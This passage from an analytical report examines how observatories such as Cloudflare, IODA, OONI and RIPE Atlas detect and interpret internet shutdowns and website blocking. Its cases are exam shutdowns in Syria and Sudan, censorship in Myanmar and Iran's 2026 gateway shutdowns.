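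Syria is also a simple case because only two autonomous systems announced addresses to the rest of the world, and both belonged to Syrian Telecom, so the national curve was almost the same as the operator's. Iraq had more than 150 such networks, and some of them, particularly in the Kurdistan region, stayed up or followed a different schedule. National traffic fell by around 87 per cent during each Iraqi shutdown, but announced IPv4 address space fell by only 20 to 25 per cent in several cases and by about 2 per cent in a few others. Relying on the route count would have badly underestimated the Iraqi shutdowns, although in Syria routes and traffic showed the same pattern.

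### The mobile cuts of 2025

After the fall of the Assad regime in December 2024, the new government continued the exam shutdowns but reduced them. It announced that it would cut only mobile service, and only near exam centres while pupils were in the exam halls. This in effect ended the nationwide withdrawal of routes.

The Internet Society reproduces the timetable from the joint ministerial statement. The table below compares that timetable with reports of a drop. Syria is three hours ahead of UTC, so the June cuts ran from 05:15 to 06:00 UTC.

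| Date in 2025 | Scheduled hours (local time) | Who reported a drop |
|---|---|---|
| 21, 24 and 29 June | 8:15–9:00 | Cloudflare |
| 3 July | 8:15–9:00 | Internet Society, from Radar and IODA graphs |
| 9 July | 8:15–9:30 | Internet Society |
| 12 and 17 July | 8:15–10:00 | Cloudflare |
| 21 July | 8:15–11:00 | Cloudflare; Internet Society, from Radar and IODA graphs |
| 28 July | 8:15–10:30 | Cloudflare |
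| 31 July and 3 August | 8:15–9:30 | Cloudflare |

This time, the announced address space shrank only partly. Belson attributes this to the cuts affecting only mobile connections. The Internet Society calls the fall in national traffic considerable, which suggests that the cuts "near exam centres" covered much of the country. Syria had more than 2,000 exam centres in 2026.

The government said fixed lines were exempt from the shutdowns, but Access Now (2025) describes all eleven as nationwide and says they affected both mobile and broadband users. A partial fall in national traffic fits either account. Separate traffic curves for mobile and fixed-line operators would be better evidence. Splitting traffic by device type would not help much, since a phone on home Wi-Fi still counts as a mobile device.

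The short June cuts would also have been hard for Cloudflare's automatic alarm to detect. A cut from 8:15 to 9:00 fills three 15-minute blocks, but the rule for sustained drops requires four. Unless traffic was slow to recover, only the single-block rule could have set off the alarm, and with Cloudflare's example thresholds that rule requires a drop of more than 60 per cent. A mobile-only cut that removed half the country's traffic for 45 minutes could therefore pass without an alarm, although anyone looking at the graph would notice it. Employees can add such events by hand, and they know when to look if the timetable has been announced.

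### Counting hits and misses

Most outages come without warning, so nobody knows how many an observatory has missed. The Syrian timetable lists cuts before the measurements are made. A scheduled cut counts as a hit if it appears in the data and a miss if it doesn't. A drop at any other time is a possible false alarm.

A drop in traffic was reported for all eleven of Syria's scheduled cuts in 2025, but Cloudflare's two quarterly reports mention only nine. They leave out 3 July and 9 July, even though Cloudflare Radar's own graph shows the first and the Internet Society reports a considerable fall in national traffic during the second. Both dates fall in the third quarter, but the report for that quarter lists only the high-school exams, which began on 12 July. The gaps are therefore in the written summaries, which Cloudflare does not claim are complete. A researcher who counted shutdowns from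 the summaries would miss 18 per cent of them.

Eleven hits are still a small sample. A method that detected only 76 per cent of such cuts on average would detect eleven in a row about one time in twenty (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The cuts were also easier to spot because people checked the graphs at hours they already knew. A fair test of the automatic alarm would compare the exam timetable with all the alarms it raised, including those on mornings without an exam.

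False alarms are harder to count. On 21 July, IODA's graph showed the scheduled drop and two more disruptions later in the day, according to the Internet Society. The timetable lists no cuts at those hours, but these two drops could still be real faults.

An outage on 10 June 2025, eleven days before the exam cuts began, shows how easily a fault can be mistaken for a shutdown. Syrian traffic fell by as much as two-thirds for two hours, announced address space shrank and queries to 1.1.1.1 rose, much as in the exam shutdowns of earlier years. But the outage reportedly affected landline internet in several provinces, and Belson found no other sign that it was deliberate. The surge in queries suggests that replies could not return, but it does not show what stopped them.

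The shutdown timetable can be wrong. On 13 June 2016, Syria's internet went down an hour and a half later than planned, a delay visible in archived routing data. Mahmoud told Madory that the network manager had been waiting for the usual call from military intelligence, which never came, until the telecommunications minister phoned in a rage. Anyone checking an instrument against the timetable would have wrongly concluded that it missed the first 90 minutes of the shutdown.

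The Internet Society also rounds down the total duration of some shutdowns. Its page for 21 July 2025 gives two hours, although the drop it describes lasted two hours and 45 minutes. The page for 9 July gives one hour for a drop of an hour and a quarter. Adding up these totals would make the shutdowns seem shorter than they were.

### Exams without a shutdown in 2026

Syria does not appear to have repeated the cuts in June 2026. In *The start of the 2026 high school exams*, the Syrian Future Movement, a political movement, commends the communications ministry for deciding not to interrupt telephone or internet service during the exams. Ohlsen's report on the second quarter of 2026 lists exam shutdowns in Iraq and Sudan but none in Syria, although ARK News' *Basic Education and Sharia Preparatory Certificate Examinations Begin Across Syrian Provinces* (2026) dates the start of these exams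 to 4 June. Her report covers only selected shutdowns and ends with June, so the omission alone would be weak evidence, but together with the ministry's decision it makes a nationwide cut that month unlikely.

These exam mornings would be a useful comparison for 2025 because they show traffic levels when pupils are in the exam halls and the networks stay on. About 464,000 candidates registered for the two sets of exams that began on 4 June. That is less than 2 per cent of the population, so their absence from the internet could not explain a large fall in national traffic.

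### Sudan's longer cuts

Ohlsen counts ten exam shutdowns in Sudan between 13 and 23 April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours, from 13:45 to 17:15 local time. That is roughly 35 hours offline in eleven days, compared with just over 15 scheduled hours in Syria in all of summer 2025. The one day without a shutdown was probably Friday 17 April, because Sudan held no exams on Fridays the year before.

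Each Sudanese cut fills 14 of Cloudflare's 15-minute blocks, so the rule for sustained drops has plenty of data. Keeping the cuts from distorting the forecast is harder. By the last days, ten cuts at the same hour would have made up a large part of the 28-day history if the software had not replaced the affected values. The April cuts are also a good test because MTN had announced the hours in advance, as Mitchell reported at the time. But the test applies only to the networks that the government ordered to shut down, since Starlink traffic continued.

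Authorities do not always carry out the shutdowns they announce. Before the exams of December 2024, the Sudanese authorities said they would cut the internet, but Access Now found no reports that they did. If an observatory had recorded no drop on those days, an analyst relying on the announcement would have wrongly concluded that it had missed several shutdowns.

Cloudflare recorded drops in Sudan's traffic from 14:00 to 17:00 local time each day from 7 to 10 July 2025, with near-complete outages at Zain and MTN and a partial one at Sudatel. Queries to 1.1.1.1 also fell, unlike in Syria's nationwide shutdowns, which suggests that packets could neither enter nor leave the affected networks. Sudan's government never acknowledged the cuts.

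Cloudflare attributes the July cuts to exams because they coincided with the last four exam days and resembled earlier exam shutdowns. Access Now is less sure, because the exams began on 29 June and the cuts started only halfway through. It notes that some observers suspected a wider effort to control information. The timing and repetition make exams the likelier explanation, but without an announcement, the July cuts cannot be used to count how many shutdowns the measurements missed. The only list of them comes from the measurements and local news reports, so it would omit any cut that both overlooked.

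## Testing connections from inside the country, with Myanmar as the example

An operator can block Facebook and leave everything else running. Its routes stay up, its addresses still respond to test packets, and its total traffic may hardly fall, because some customers switch to other sites and others reach Facebook through a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN is an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere that hides the sites a customer visits from the operator. To detect such a block, somebody has to try to open Facebook from inside the country.

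Since the military coup of 1 February 2021, people in Myanmar have faced nationwide outages, local shutdowns and blocks on particular sites, sometimes in the same week. Volunteers have kept testing connections throughout, and researchers have compared their results with data from abroad.

### How OONI tests a website

OONI's most widely used test, Web Connectivity, repeats the steps a browser takes to open a page. It tests sites on lists kept by the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, and volunteers can add others.

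The app first finds out which resolver the device uses. It looks up a special name, such as whoami.akamai.com, and the answer contains the resolver's address. This matters because the resolver may not belong to the volunteer's operator. OONI describes a test from Australia that recorded the BBC's site as blocked because the volunteer's device was using a Russian resolver. Conversely, if the device uses Google's resolver, the test will miss any false answers that the local operator's resolver gives.

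The app then asks the resolver for the site's address. An operator can block a site at this step by having its resolver return a wrong address or an error meaning the name does not exist.

Next, the app tries to open a TCP connection to each address it received. If the operator's routers discard all packets to an address, which engineers call IP blocking, the attempt times out.

For an encrypted site, the device and the server must also agree on how to encrypt their exchange, a step called the TLS handshake. The device's opening message usually contains the site's name unencrypted, so filtering equipment can read it and break the connection. In February 2023, a test of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's site in Pakistan found the right address and connected to it, but the connection was reset immediately after the opening message. OONI says this may indicate deep packet inspection, in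 which equipment examines the contents of packets as well as their addresses.

Finally, the app requests the page. According to OONI's *Web Connectivity*, a control server on an uncensored network performs the same lookup, connection and request, and the software compares the two sets of results. It treats the pages as different if their status codes differ, or if their length, header names and titles all differ. A difference in length alone means little, since a news site may change its front page between two visits.

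The step at which a test fails indicates how the operator may have blocked the site. On 4 February 2021, a device in Myanmar received the correct addresses for facebook.com but could not connect to them, which suggests IP blocking. Most other tests of Facebook in the country that month also showed signs of interference.

### Anomalies and confirmed blocks

OONI labels a result "confirmed" only if it matches a fingerprint, which is either a known notice page or an address that a resolver is known to return for blocked sites. OONI's staff review each fingerprint by hand before adding it to the database. Other results that differ from the control measurement count as "anomalies". IP blocking leaves no fingerprint, because a timeout looks the same whether a censor or a faulty cable caused it. A country whose operators rely on IP blocking will therefore have few confirmed blocks, however many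 sites they block.

Anomalies can far outnumber confirmed blocks. Internet in Myanmar's *The Volunteers Who Keep Myanmar's Internet Visible* lists 5,276 OONI measurements from the country for 27 April 2026. Of these, 14.5 per cent, or about 765, were anomalies, and only 61 were confirmed blocks. Counting only confirmed blocks would make censorship in Myanmar look rare, but counting every anomaly would include false alarms.

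False alarms have many causes. The volunteer's mobile connection may drop, or the site's server may be unreliable. Large sites direct users to a nearby server, so a lookup in Yangon and the control lookup can return different addresses that are both correct. Some sites show different pages in different countries. Faults in the app or in OONI's systems can also produce anomalies.

The best protection is to repeat the test on the same network. If one test in ten fails by chance on a poor connection, three independent tests would all fail by chance only once in a thousand times. But three tests within the same hour are not independent, because one fault can spoil them all. Three failures spread over three weeks, each at the same step, are much stronger evidence. OONI sets no minimum number of tests. It also advises checking how often the site fails elsewhere in the world, which helps to identify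 a broken server.

A further label, "failed", covers tests that did not run properly. Researchers often discard these results because many come from software bugs, but OONI advises looking at them first, since censorship can also cause a test to fail.

### The risk to volunteers

Anyone who monitors a volunteer's connection can see that OONI's app is running. The test lists include pornography and other material that may be illegal to open, and in some countries the authorities could treat network measurement itself as espionage. OONI warns that volunteers could face fines, violence or prison. It knows of no user who has suffered consequences, but someone under arrest may be unable to tell OONI.

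The app publishes its results by default, with the time of the test and the volunteer's network and approximate location. OONI tries not to publish IP addresses, but an operator that keeps detailed records could check them against the published times and sites to try to identify the volunteer. The app's optional speed test adds another risk because M-Lab, which runs the test's servers, publishes users' IP addresses.

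In Myanmar, soldiers and police at checkpoints search phones for signs that the owner reads independent media, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *How the military blocked independent media during the 2025-6 elections* (2026). Having OONI's app on a phone could arouse suspicion even if nobody had noticed its traffic.

### RIPE Atlas probes

RIPE Atlas probes, which volunteers can also install as software, run a standing set of measurements to well-known targets, repeating some of them every four minutes. A ping measures how long another machine takes to reply, and a traceroute lists the routers along the way to it. The platform produced about 1.5 billion results on 1 November 2025, according to Nosyk's *A Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas*.

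Researchers can also order their own measurements, including name lookups and TLS handshakes, which they could in principle use to look for blocked sites. Nosyk asks them not to, because the requests would come from the home of a volunteer who did not choose the site and may not know about the test.

The probes are more useful for detecting outages. Each probe stays in contact with a controller, which is one of the platform's servers. The probe's public record shows whether it is connected. If several probes in one network disconnect within minutes of each other, the network has probably lost its link to the outside world. If only one disconnects, somebody may have unplugged it.

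The platform can also fail. In June 2024, an unresponsive controller affected about 10 per cent of all probes, according to RIPE NCC's *Partial outage on RIPE Atlas infrastructure* (2024). Two months later, another fault kept probes from reaching their controllers, and RIPE NCC's *Issue with RIPE Atlas probes* (2024) warned that the system might list them as disconnected. Before treating disconnections in Yemen as an outage there, an analyst should check whether probes in other countries disconnected at the same time.

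RIPE Atlas had 13,421 connected probes in February 2026, distributed very unevenly. Germany and the United States have 28.5 per cent of them, while 34 countries have only one. Even where coverage is better, two-thirds of the networks that host a probe have just one. When Sudan's networks failed in September 2013, RIPE Labs had a probe in only one network there, SudREN, which connects universities and research institutes.

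One probe can show when its own connection failed, and its last traceroutes may show where the path broke, but it cannot show that the rest of the country went offline. Two or three probes with competing operators can support a broader claim if they disconnect together, although a power cut could cause this as easily as a government order. They would probably miss a mobile data shutdown, because many probes appear to be on home connections. The number of connected probes changes from day to day, so any claim about Sudan, Yemen, Syria or Myanmar that relies on RIPE Atlas should state how many were connected just before the event and in which networks.

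A single probe is also easier to trace to its host. RIPE NCC's *Probes* explains that the platform shifts each published location by 80 to 400 metres, but the shifted location still reveals the neighbourhood.

### Myanmar's outages after the coup

When Myanmar's military government cut off the internet in 2007, the country had only two providers, both under state control. By 2021 it had many more, including the foreign companies Telenor and Ooredoo, which might have made a nationwide shutdown harder.

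*A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar* (Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues, 2021) combined several kinds of data to follow what happened after the coup. IODA supplied counts of routes, replies to probes and sources of telescope traffic. Kentik added up its flow records for each network in Myanmar from 30 January to 5 May. OONI contributed website tests from February to April, and route collectors provided the full record of route announcements.

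The table compares the view from IODA with the view from Kentik. Times are local, six and a half hours ahead of UTC.

| Event in 2021 | IODA's data | Kentik's traffic data |
|---|---|---|
| Coup, 1 February, from 03:30 | Visible /24 blocks fell from 695 to 376 | Little change in the national total, clear drops at several operators |
| Weekend outage, from 6 February, 28 hours | Clear drop, but some networks seemed to stay connected | Almost no traffic |
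| Nightly cuts, 14 February to 28 April, from 01:00 | Clear drop | Almost no traffic |
| Mobile data restrictions, from 15 March | No visible change | Large drop at four mobile operators, even by day |

On the day of the coup, operators lost connectivity at different times. Ooredoo and Telenor began to go offline at 03:30, and the state operator MPT and the military-owned Mytel followed after 06:30. Frontiir and YTP stayed largely online. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that there was no central switch and that each company acted on its own orders. Human Rights Myanmar reports that soldiers raided the operators' offices at 03:00, half an hour before the first networks failed, which supports this conclusion.

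The weekend outage was better organised. The operators still went offline at somewhat different times, but most returned together. IODA's data suggested that parts of some networks were still up, whereas Kentik saw almost no traffic. Both can be right, because an operator's routers may continue to answer test packets after its customers have lost their connections. Kentik's figures therefore more accurately reflect what people at home experienced.

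The nightly cuts continued for 72 nights and usually lasted eight hours, for a total of about 24 days offline. They began and ended at the same moment at most operators. Padmanabhan and colleagues see this growing precision as a sign that the military had consolidated its power, and they suggest that researchers could use control over the internet as an indicator of political control. The data fit that reading, but operators could also have become more precise through practice, for example by writing scripts to cut service at one o'clock every morning.

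Neither Kentik's data nor IODA's would have been enough alone. IODA can time a night-time outage precisely, while Kentik's data makes one harder to spot because traffic is low at night anyway. But IODA did not detect the mobile restrictions, just as it later did not detect Pakistan's election-day shutdown. Kentik's figures for individual operators showed that these restrictions applied to mobile service, since traffic at a large fixed-line provider fell only during the nightly cuts.

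### Blocks that spread beyond their targets

On 4 February 2021, operators began blocking Facebook, and a day later Twitter. OONI's tests showed mostly IP blocking, whereas in 2020 false answers from DNS resolvers had been more common. OONI had confirmed 174 blocked domain names on Telenor's network that year.

The blocks were inconsistent. Some sites opened on one network but not on another. Frontiir blocked one of Facebook's addresses and left another open. Within a single company, some resolvers gave false answers while others gave correct ones. Padmanabhan and colleagues take this as evidence that operators carried out the blocks independently, perhaps with incomplete lists of addresses.

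IP blocking can also block sites by accident, because many sites may share one address. Wendzel and colleagues call this overblocking. From 24 to 27 February, four networks in Myanmar blocked a Google address used by Snapchat, a site about pagan festivals and a tool for getting around censorship. In March, tests began to fail for a coronavirus map and another anti-censorship tool that shared an address at Fastly, a company that delivers other firms' websites. A search suggested that blocking that address could affect more than 10,000 other sites there.

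One attempt to block Twitter affected other countries. On 5 February, the provider Campana Mythic announced the prefix 104.244.42.0/24, which belongs to Twitter, as its own. It probably meant to divert its customers' Twitter traffic and discard it. The announcement leaked to operators in Singapore and Vietnam, which passed it on, and some Twitter traffic from outside Myanmar went to Campana Mythic instead. Route collectors normally cannot detect that an operator has blocked a site, but they could in this case because the operator used a route announcement to block it.

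The number of volunteers also affects these findings. Many more people ran tests in February than in the following months, partly because the hacker collective Anonymous had encouraged them to. A site may appear blocked on fewer networks in April only because fewer people tested it.

### Blocking during the 2025–26 elections

The military held elections in stages in December 2025 and January 2026. Human Rights Myanmar analysed 198,000 OONI measurements from January 2025 to January 2026 and compared blocking before the campaign with blocking during the three-month countdown from September to December. The figures are the percentages of access attempts that the organisation counts as blocked.

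| Site or service | Before the countdown | During the countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Large independent media, average | 79 | 93 |
| Myanmar Now | 85 | 98 |
| The Irrawaddy | 75 | 98 |
| Frontier Myanmar | 57 | 95 |
| Eleven Media | 1 | 1 |
| Facebook | 72 | 98 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 64 | 88 |
| TikTok | 16 | 12 |
| Telegram | 15 | 5 |

These are tests by OONI's volunteers, although Human Rights Myanmar describes them as attempts by the public. A rate of 93 per cent means that 93 out of 100 tests failed in a way that suggested blocking. It does not mean 93 per cent of readers were shut out, because many use VPNs. Without figures for how many people tried to open the sites, the increase of 14 percentage points cannot show that millions more people lost access, although Human Rights Myanmar suggests it does.

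According to Human Rights Myanmar, Eleven Media operates in Myanmar under the regime and censors itself heavily. Tests of its site almost never failed. If poor connections had caused most of the failures, these tests should have failed often too. Results for Facebook and Telegram also moved in opposite directions, which makes a general deterioration of the networks less likely.

A change in the mix of operators is harder to rule out. Suppose one operator blocks every test of a news site and another blocks 60 per cent. If each accounts for half of the tests, the national rate is 80 per cent. If the first later accounts for 80 per cent of the tests, the national rate rises to 92 per cent, even though neither operator has changed its blocking. In Myanmar, the strictest operators during the countdown included MPT, with 100 per cent of tests blocked, and Mytel, with 98 per cent. Separate figures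 for each operator before and after September would show how much of the national increase came from tighter blocking. The mix would have to shift a great deal to raise Frontier Myanmar's blocking rate from 57 to 95 per cent, so some tightening is likely.

Blocking of the large independent media fell to 85 per cent after the end of January. Human Rights Myanmar attributes the drop to the end of the election. The same caution applies to this figure, and the data set's stated period ends in January.

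Human Rights Myanmar also says that the military hid 98 per cent of the blocks behind technical errors. The other 2 per cent returned a notice page or a known false address, which is close to OONI's definition of "confirmed". Users could therefore seldom recognise the censorship. The figure is weaker evidence that the military meant to deceive them, because IP blocking produces a timeout whatever the motive. Stronger evidence of secrecy is that the military issues its blocking orders under the Official Secrets Act, so anyone who leaks them risks prison.

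### Evidence of filtering equipment

Operators can block addresses with ordinary routers. To recognise a site's name during a TLS handshake, or to detect VPN traffic, they need equipment that inspects packets more closely. By 2024, over a dozen telecommunications and internet companies in Myanmar had installed surveillance and censorship technology for the military, according to Freedom House's 2025 country report, *Myanmar*. The report relies on a September 2025 technical analysis by the research group InterSecLab of how a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, exports technology like China's Great Firewall to authoritarian governments.

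Freedom House repeats this finding without independently confirming it. It also reports that the authorities blocked the messaging app Signal and major VPNs in June and July 2024, which would fit the arrival of new equipment. OONI's data are also compatible with such equipment, since Human Rights Myanmar lists connection resets among the typical failures, but one cannot tell from a reset who made the device that caused it. The case for Geedge's involvement therefore depends on InterSecLab's analysis.

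The tests are better at showing how centralised the filtering is. If all of Myanmar's traffic passed through one national firewall, customers of every operator should find the same sites blocked, and a new firewall should change all networks in the same way at about the same time. Human Rights Myanmar found differences between operators even during the election countdown. Some private companies appear to have used weaker methods, possibly false answers from their resolvers, which customers can avoid by choosing another resolver. It does not name the companies, to protect them from the military. The differences suggest the operators were still doing at least some of the blocking themselves.

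### Who is missing from the measurements

The 93 per cent for independent media is far above the rates on Internet in Myanmar's *Internet Observatory*, a dashboard that combines OONI's results with Cloudflare's traffic data. Between 21 April and 19 May 2026, the dashboard's daily share of anomalies ranged from 11.9 to 19.4 per cent. Human Rights Myanmar selected sites that the military had targeted, whereas the dashboard appears to include tests of all kinds, many of sites and services that nobody blocks. The dashboard's lower rates therefore do not mean that the military had lifted most of its blocks.

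The number of tests also varies widely, from 1,308 to 8,149 a day in that period. For 20 May, the day of its last update, the dashboard showed an anomaly rate of zero, but this was based on only six measurements, too few to conclude that censorship in Myanmar had ended.

Volunteers with no connection cannot send tests, so a shutdown can lower the measured national rate of blocking even as access gets worse. Suppose a country has two regions that each send 1,000 tests a day. In one, 95 per cent of the tests detect a block, and in the other, 75 per cent. The national rate is 85 per cent. If the army then cuts off the first region completely, its tests stop arriving and the national rate falls to 75 per cent, which would make censorship seem to have eased.

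In late 2025, more than 130 of Myanmar's 330 townships were under a communications blackout, according to Internet in Myanmar. If all townships had the same population, the blocking rate would leave out about 39 per cent of the country's people. Human Rights Myanmar's figure of 93 per cent therefore covers only the networks that still worked, in places where somebody was willing to run a test.

The missing townships are also hard to spot in the data. Each measurement records the volunteer's country and network, according to OONI, but a large operator such as MPT uses the same network number across many parts of Myanmar. If MPT's masts in a conflict area are off, its customers in Yangon can keep running tests, and the figures for MPT will look complete.

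## Working out how and why a network was cut

Each way of cutting a network affects some signals more than others, so researchers can often infer the method from which signals fell and which held steady. The table gives an example of each common pattern.

| What changes | What stays much the same | Likely method or fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, replies to probes and traffic fall | Little | Withdrawn routes, or core equipment without power | Sudatel, May 2023 |
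| Replies to probes and traffic fall | IPv4 routes | A gateway that discards packets | Iran, 2026 |
| Mobile traffic falls | Routes and most replies | A shutdown of mobile service | Pakistan, February 2024 |
| Tests of particular sites fail | Routes, replies and most traffic | Blocking | Facebook in Myanmar, 2021 |
| Delays rise and some traffic disappears | Most connections | A damaged cable, with other routes still working | United Arab Emirates, September 2025 |

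The motive is a separate question, as the power failures in Sudan showed.

### Iran's shutdown of January 2026

Iran's authorities cut the country off from the global internet twice in the first half of 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during nationwide protests, and the second on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel launched air strikes. Most of Iran's international traffic passes through one state-owned gateway, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A smaller gateway mainly serves universities and research institutes.

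*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs the January events from the public data and reports of seven monitoring groups, along with traffic figures from one of TIC's foreign upstreams.

At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, TIC began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer addressing system, and nearly all Iranian IPv6 routes vanished within hours. Few users can have noticed, because IPv6 usually accounted for less than 1 per cent of the traffic entering Iran. IPv4 traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC, or 20:00 in Iran, and had almost stopped by 18:45 UTC. At about 19:00 UTC, TIC also disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom.

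Most of Iran's IPv4 routes survived one of the most severe shutdowns on record, so an observer who watched only those routes would have missed it. IODA's count of visible /24 blocks dipped by about 12 per cent. The dip was apparently brief, since Aceto and colleagues put the routed address space after 8 January at about 98 per cent of its earlier level. But the response to IODA's probes dropped to 3 per cent, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026).

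The loss of IPv6 came almost five hours before traffic fell. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) suggests that it may have been an early sign of the shutdown, though probably not its cause. It has been a poor warning sign so far, since Cloudflare saw no comparable change before the February shutdown, only the usual volatility in Iran's IPv6 address space.

Other possible signs included reports of local cuts and severe slowdowns from people in Tehran and several provincial cities, starting on 29 December. By 4 January, the web traffic that Cloudflare classifies as human had also fallen to about 35 per cent of its maximum, while the share from automated programs had grown. Aceto and colleagues think that unreliable connections drove people away but hardly affected the programs. That is plausible, but 2 January was a public holiday, and the protests may have changed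 how people used the internet.

The study's main weakness is that its sources overlap. Whisper, a security company, built its Iran dashboard on data from IODA, RIPE and Cloudflare, and the rights project FilterWatch relied mainly on IODA, Kentik and Cloudflare for its measurements. Agreement among the seven groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent measurements would be. The upstream provider's figures are independent, but they are daily averages from an unnamed company, and a confidentiality agreement prevents other researchers from checking them.

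### How a route can remain while packets disappear

Suppose a server in Frankfurt sends a packet to a customer in Tehran. TIC still announces a route to the customer's address, so each network along the way passes the packet on. When the packet reaches TIC, a router looks up the address in its forwarding table, which lists where to send packets for each range of addresses. Engineers can add an entry, called a null route, that discards everything for a given range. They can also install a filter that discards all packets except those to or from approved addresses. Either way, the route collectors record no change, because TIC has not altered its announcements.

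A filter would have let the authorities keep some users online. Cloudflare recorded a little traffic leaving Iran throughout the second shutdown, which fits reports of "white SIM cards" that gave selected people access to approved sites. These users still needed a route for replies, which may be one reason TIC left its routes in place.

In a preprint, *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) compared archived routes from four shutdowns. In November 2019, the share of Iran's allocated IPv4 prefixes with a visible route fell from 85.1 to 54.7 per cent as about 440 prefixes disappeared. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, the share stayed between 80 and 88 per cent. Some prefixes normally have no visible route because Iran keeps part of its address space in reserve or for domestic use.

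The finding for 2022 is less certain than the one for 2026. In 2022 the authorities cut mobile networks every night, but the archived snapshots were taken at about 03:30 Iranian time, outside the curfew hours. IODA's continuous data show a small nightly dip in routes that the snapshots could not capture.

### Testing the gateway from five cities

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka checked whether packets could get through by sending test packets from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. They repeatedly probed the same address in each of 4,417 Iranian prefixes. Between 7 and 25 April, 96.5 to 97.4 per cent of the prefixes did not answer, depending on the city the packets were sent from.

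On 26 May, the day the authorities had announced for the restoration, the share of prefixes that answered rose from about 2 to 10.5 per cent within roughly 18 hours. About 430 prefixes changed at all five locations. Over the same days, the share of Iran's prefixes with a visible route rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Separate repairs at hundreds of networks are very unlikely to have produced such a uniform change, so it is good evidence that somebody lifted a restriction centrally.

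The 10.5 per cent is informative only when compared with the figures at other times, because many of the chosen addresses may have had no device behind them, or a firewall that ignored the probes. It does not mean that a tenth of Iran was back online. Cloudflare's traffic figures are a better guide to how much service had returned. On 27 May, traffic was at 40 per cent of its level before the shutdown, according to Ohlsen.

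The probes also cannot distinguish a null route from a firewall. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka acknowledge this in their results, but in their introduction they state as fact that TIC used null routes. The evidence supports only the broader claim that traffic was filtered at the gateway. The probing began more than five weeks into the shutdown, and none of the measurements covered Iran's domestic network.

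The preprint's evidence for the start of the January shutdown comes from Censys, a company that scans the internet daily and lists the devices that respond. Between 7 and 16 January, the number of visible devices fell by 98.7 per cent at state telecom operators, 95.5 per cent at commercial providers and 94.4 per cent on mobile networks. Such similar losses suggest that the networks were cut at a shared gateway. In Myanmar in 2021, by contrast, operators carried out their orders separately, and some networks stayed largely online on the day of the coup.

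### Three million devices that did not exist

After each restoration, Iran seemed to have far more devices online than before, according to Censys data. The count was about 935,000 in early January, fell to 19,000 during the first shutdown and then climbed above 3.3 million. It nearly reached that level again in June. In Turkey, which Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used for comparison, the count stayed between 1.3 and 1.53 million.

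About 89 per cent of the devices that Censys listed in Iran at these peaks answered on port 5353, which devices normally use to find printers and other services on a local network. The answers contained no data. To find out what was sending them, the two researchers queried all 256 addresses in each of 20 affected blocks. About 93 per cent of the addresses answered queries from four of the five cities, and 67 per cent answered queries from New York. Every answer was 46 bytes long, and most of the addresses ending in .0 or .255, which could not belong to individual devices, answered too. A query for a random, nonexistent name got no such answer. Equipment at Iran's gateway was evidently generating the answers.

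The false replies could also have made the blackout seem to ease. Between 6 April and 19 May, the Censys count rose from about 11,000 to 73,000, although the probes from the five cities showed no improvement. IODA's probes use a different protocol, so its figures do not necessarily contain the same error.

Some networks that appeared to survive the shutdown were not behind TIC's gateway. About 98 per cent of the observed routes to ArvanCloud, a company that delivers other firms' websites, ran through foreign networks. Several smaller networks had no route through Iran even before the shutdown. A geolocation database had placed their addresses in Iran, so a count by country included foreign servers among the Iranian networks that stayed online.

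### Why the dates differ

Cloudflare says the long shutdown began on 28 February and lasted 88 days, whereas Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka say it began on 1 March and lasted 86. They differ because Censys, the source of the later date, keeps listing a device for up to 72 hours after it stops answering. On 28 February, about four times as many devices as usual had just stopped answering, and a day later 99.1 per cent of those listed were not answering. Cloudflare's traffic figures have no such delay and show a sharp drop at about 07:00 UTC on 28 February, so the earlier date is better.

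The end of the January shutdown is harder to date. Aceto and colleagues put it at 18 January, when the first traffic returned, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka at 25 January. Cloudflare saw short-lived recoveries on 21 and 25 January and a stronger one from 27 January. Depending on which date is used, the shutdown lasted between ten and nineteen days. Even at the latest date, traffic was still only about a quarter of its earlier level, and WhatsApp, which had mostly worked before the shutdown, was completely blocked.

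### How shutdowns differ from other outages

There was never much doubt that Iran caused its own shutdowns. In less obvious cases, analysts look for clues in the timing and shape of an outage. In *Destination Unreachable* (2023), Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues tested several of these clues on nationwide outages between January 2018 and August 2021. They merged IODA's hand-checked list of outages with Access Now's list of shutdowns, which gave them 219 shutdowns in 35 countries and 714 other outages in 150 countries.

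They could compare exact times only for events on IODA's list, which included 182 of the shutdowns.

| Clue | Shutdowns | Other outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Duration a multiple of 30 minutes | Over 55% | 15% |
| Start on the hour or half-hour (UTC) | 87.4% | 39.6% |
| Median time since the last such event in the country | 1 day | 39 days |
| Exactly one, two, three or four days after the last such event | 67.7% | 0.17% |
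| Drop in all three IODA signals | 94.5% | 55.3% |

A start time on the hour or half-hour does not by itself show that an outage was a shutdown. IODA measures in steps of five and ten minutes, so if every outage started on a ten-minute mark, a third would start on the hour or half-hour by chance. Accidents are also much more common than shutdowns in this data set. About 159 of the shutdowns and 285 of the other outages began on the hour or half-hour, so an outage that began then had only a 36 per cent chance of being a shutdown.

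Outages that recur at the same time on successive days are a strong clue that someone is cutting the network deliberately, because shutdowns for exams and curfews follow a timetable and cable breaks do not. This clue is not available during the first outage of a series, when journalists most want an answer.

Political events help explain an outage sooner. A country had a 1.6 per cent chance of a shutdown on an election day and a 0.1 per cent chance on any other day. The chance of another kind of outage differed little, at 0.3 per cent on election days and 0.2 per cent on other days. Based on these rounded figures, roughly five in six outages on election days were shutdowns, compared with one in three on other days. The chance of a shutdown on the day of a coup was higher still, at 28.6 per cent, but that figure is based on only seven coups.

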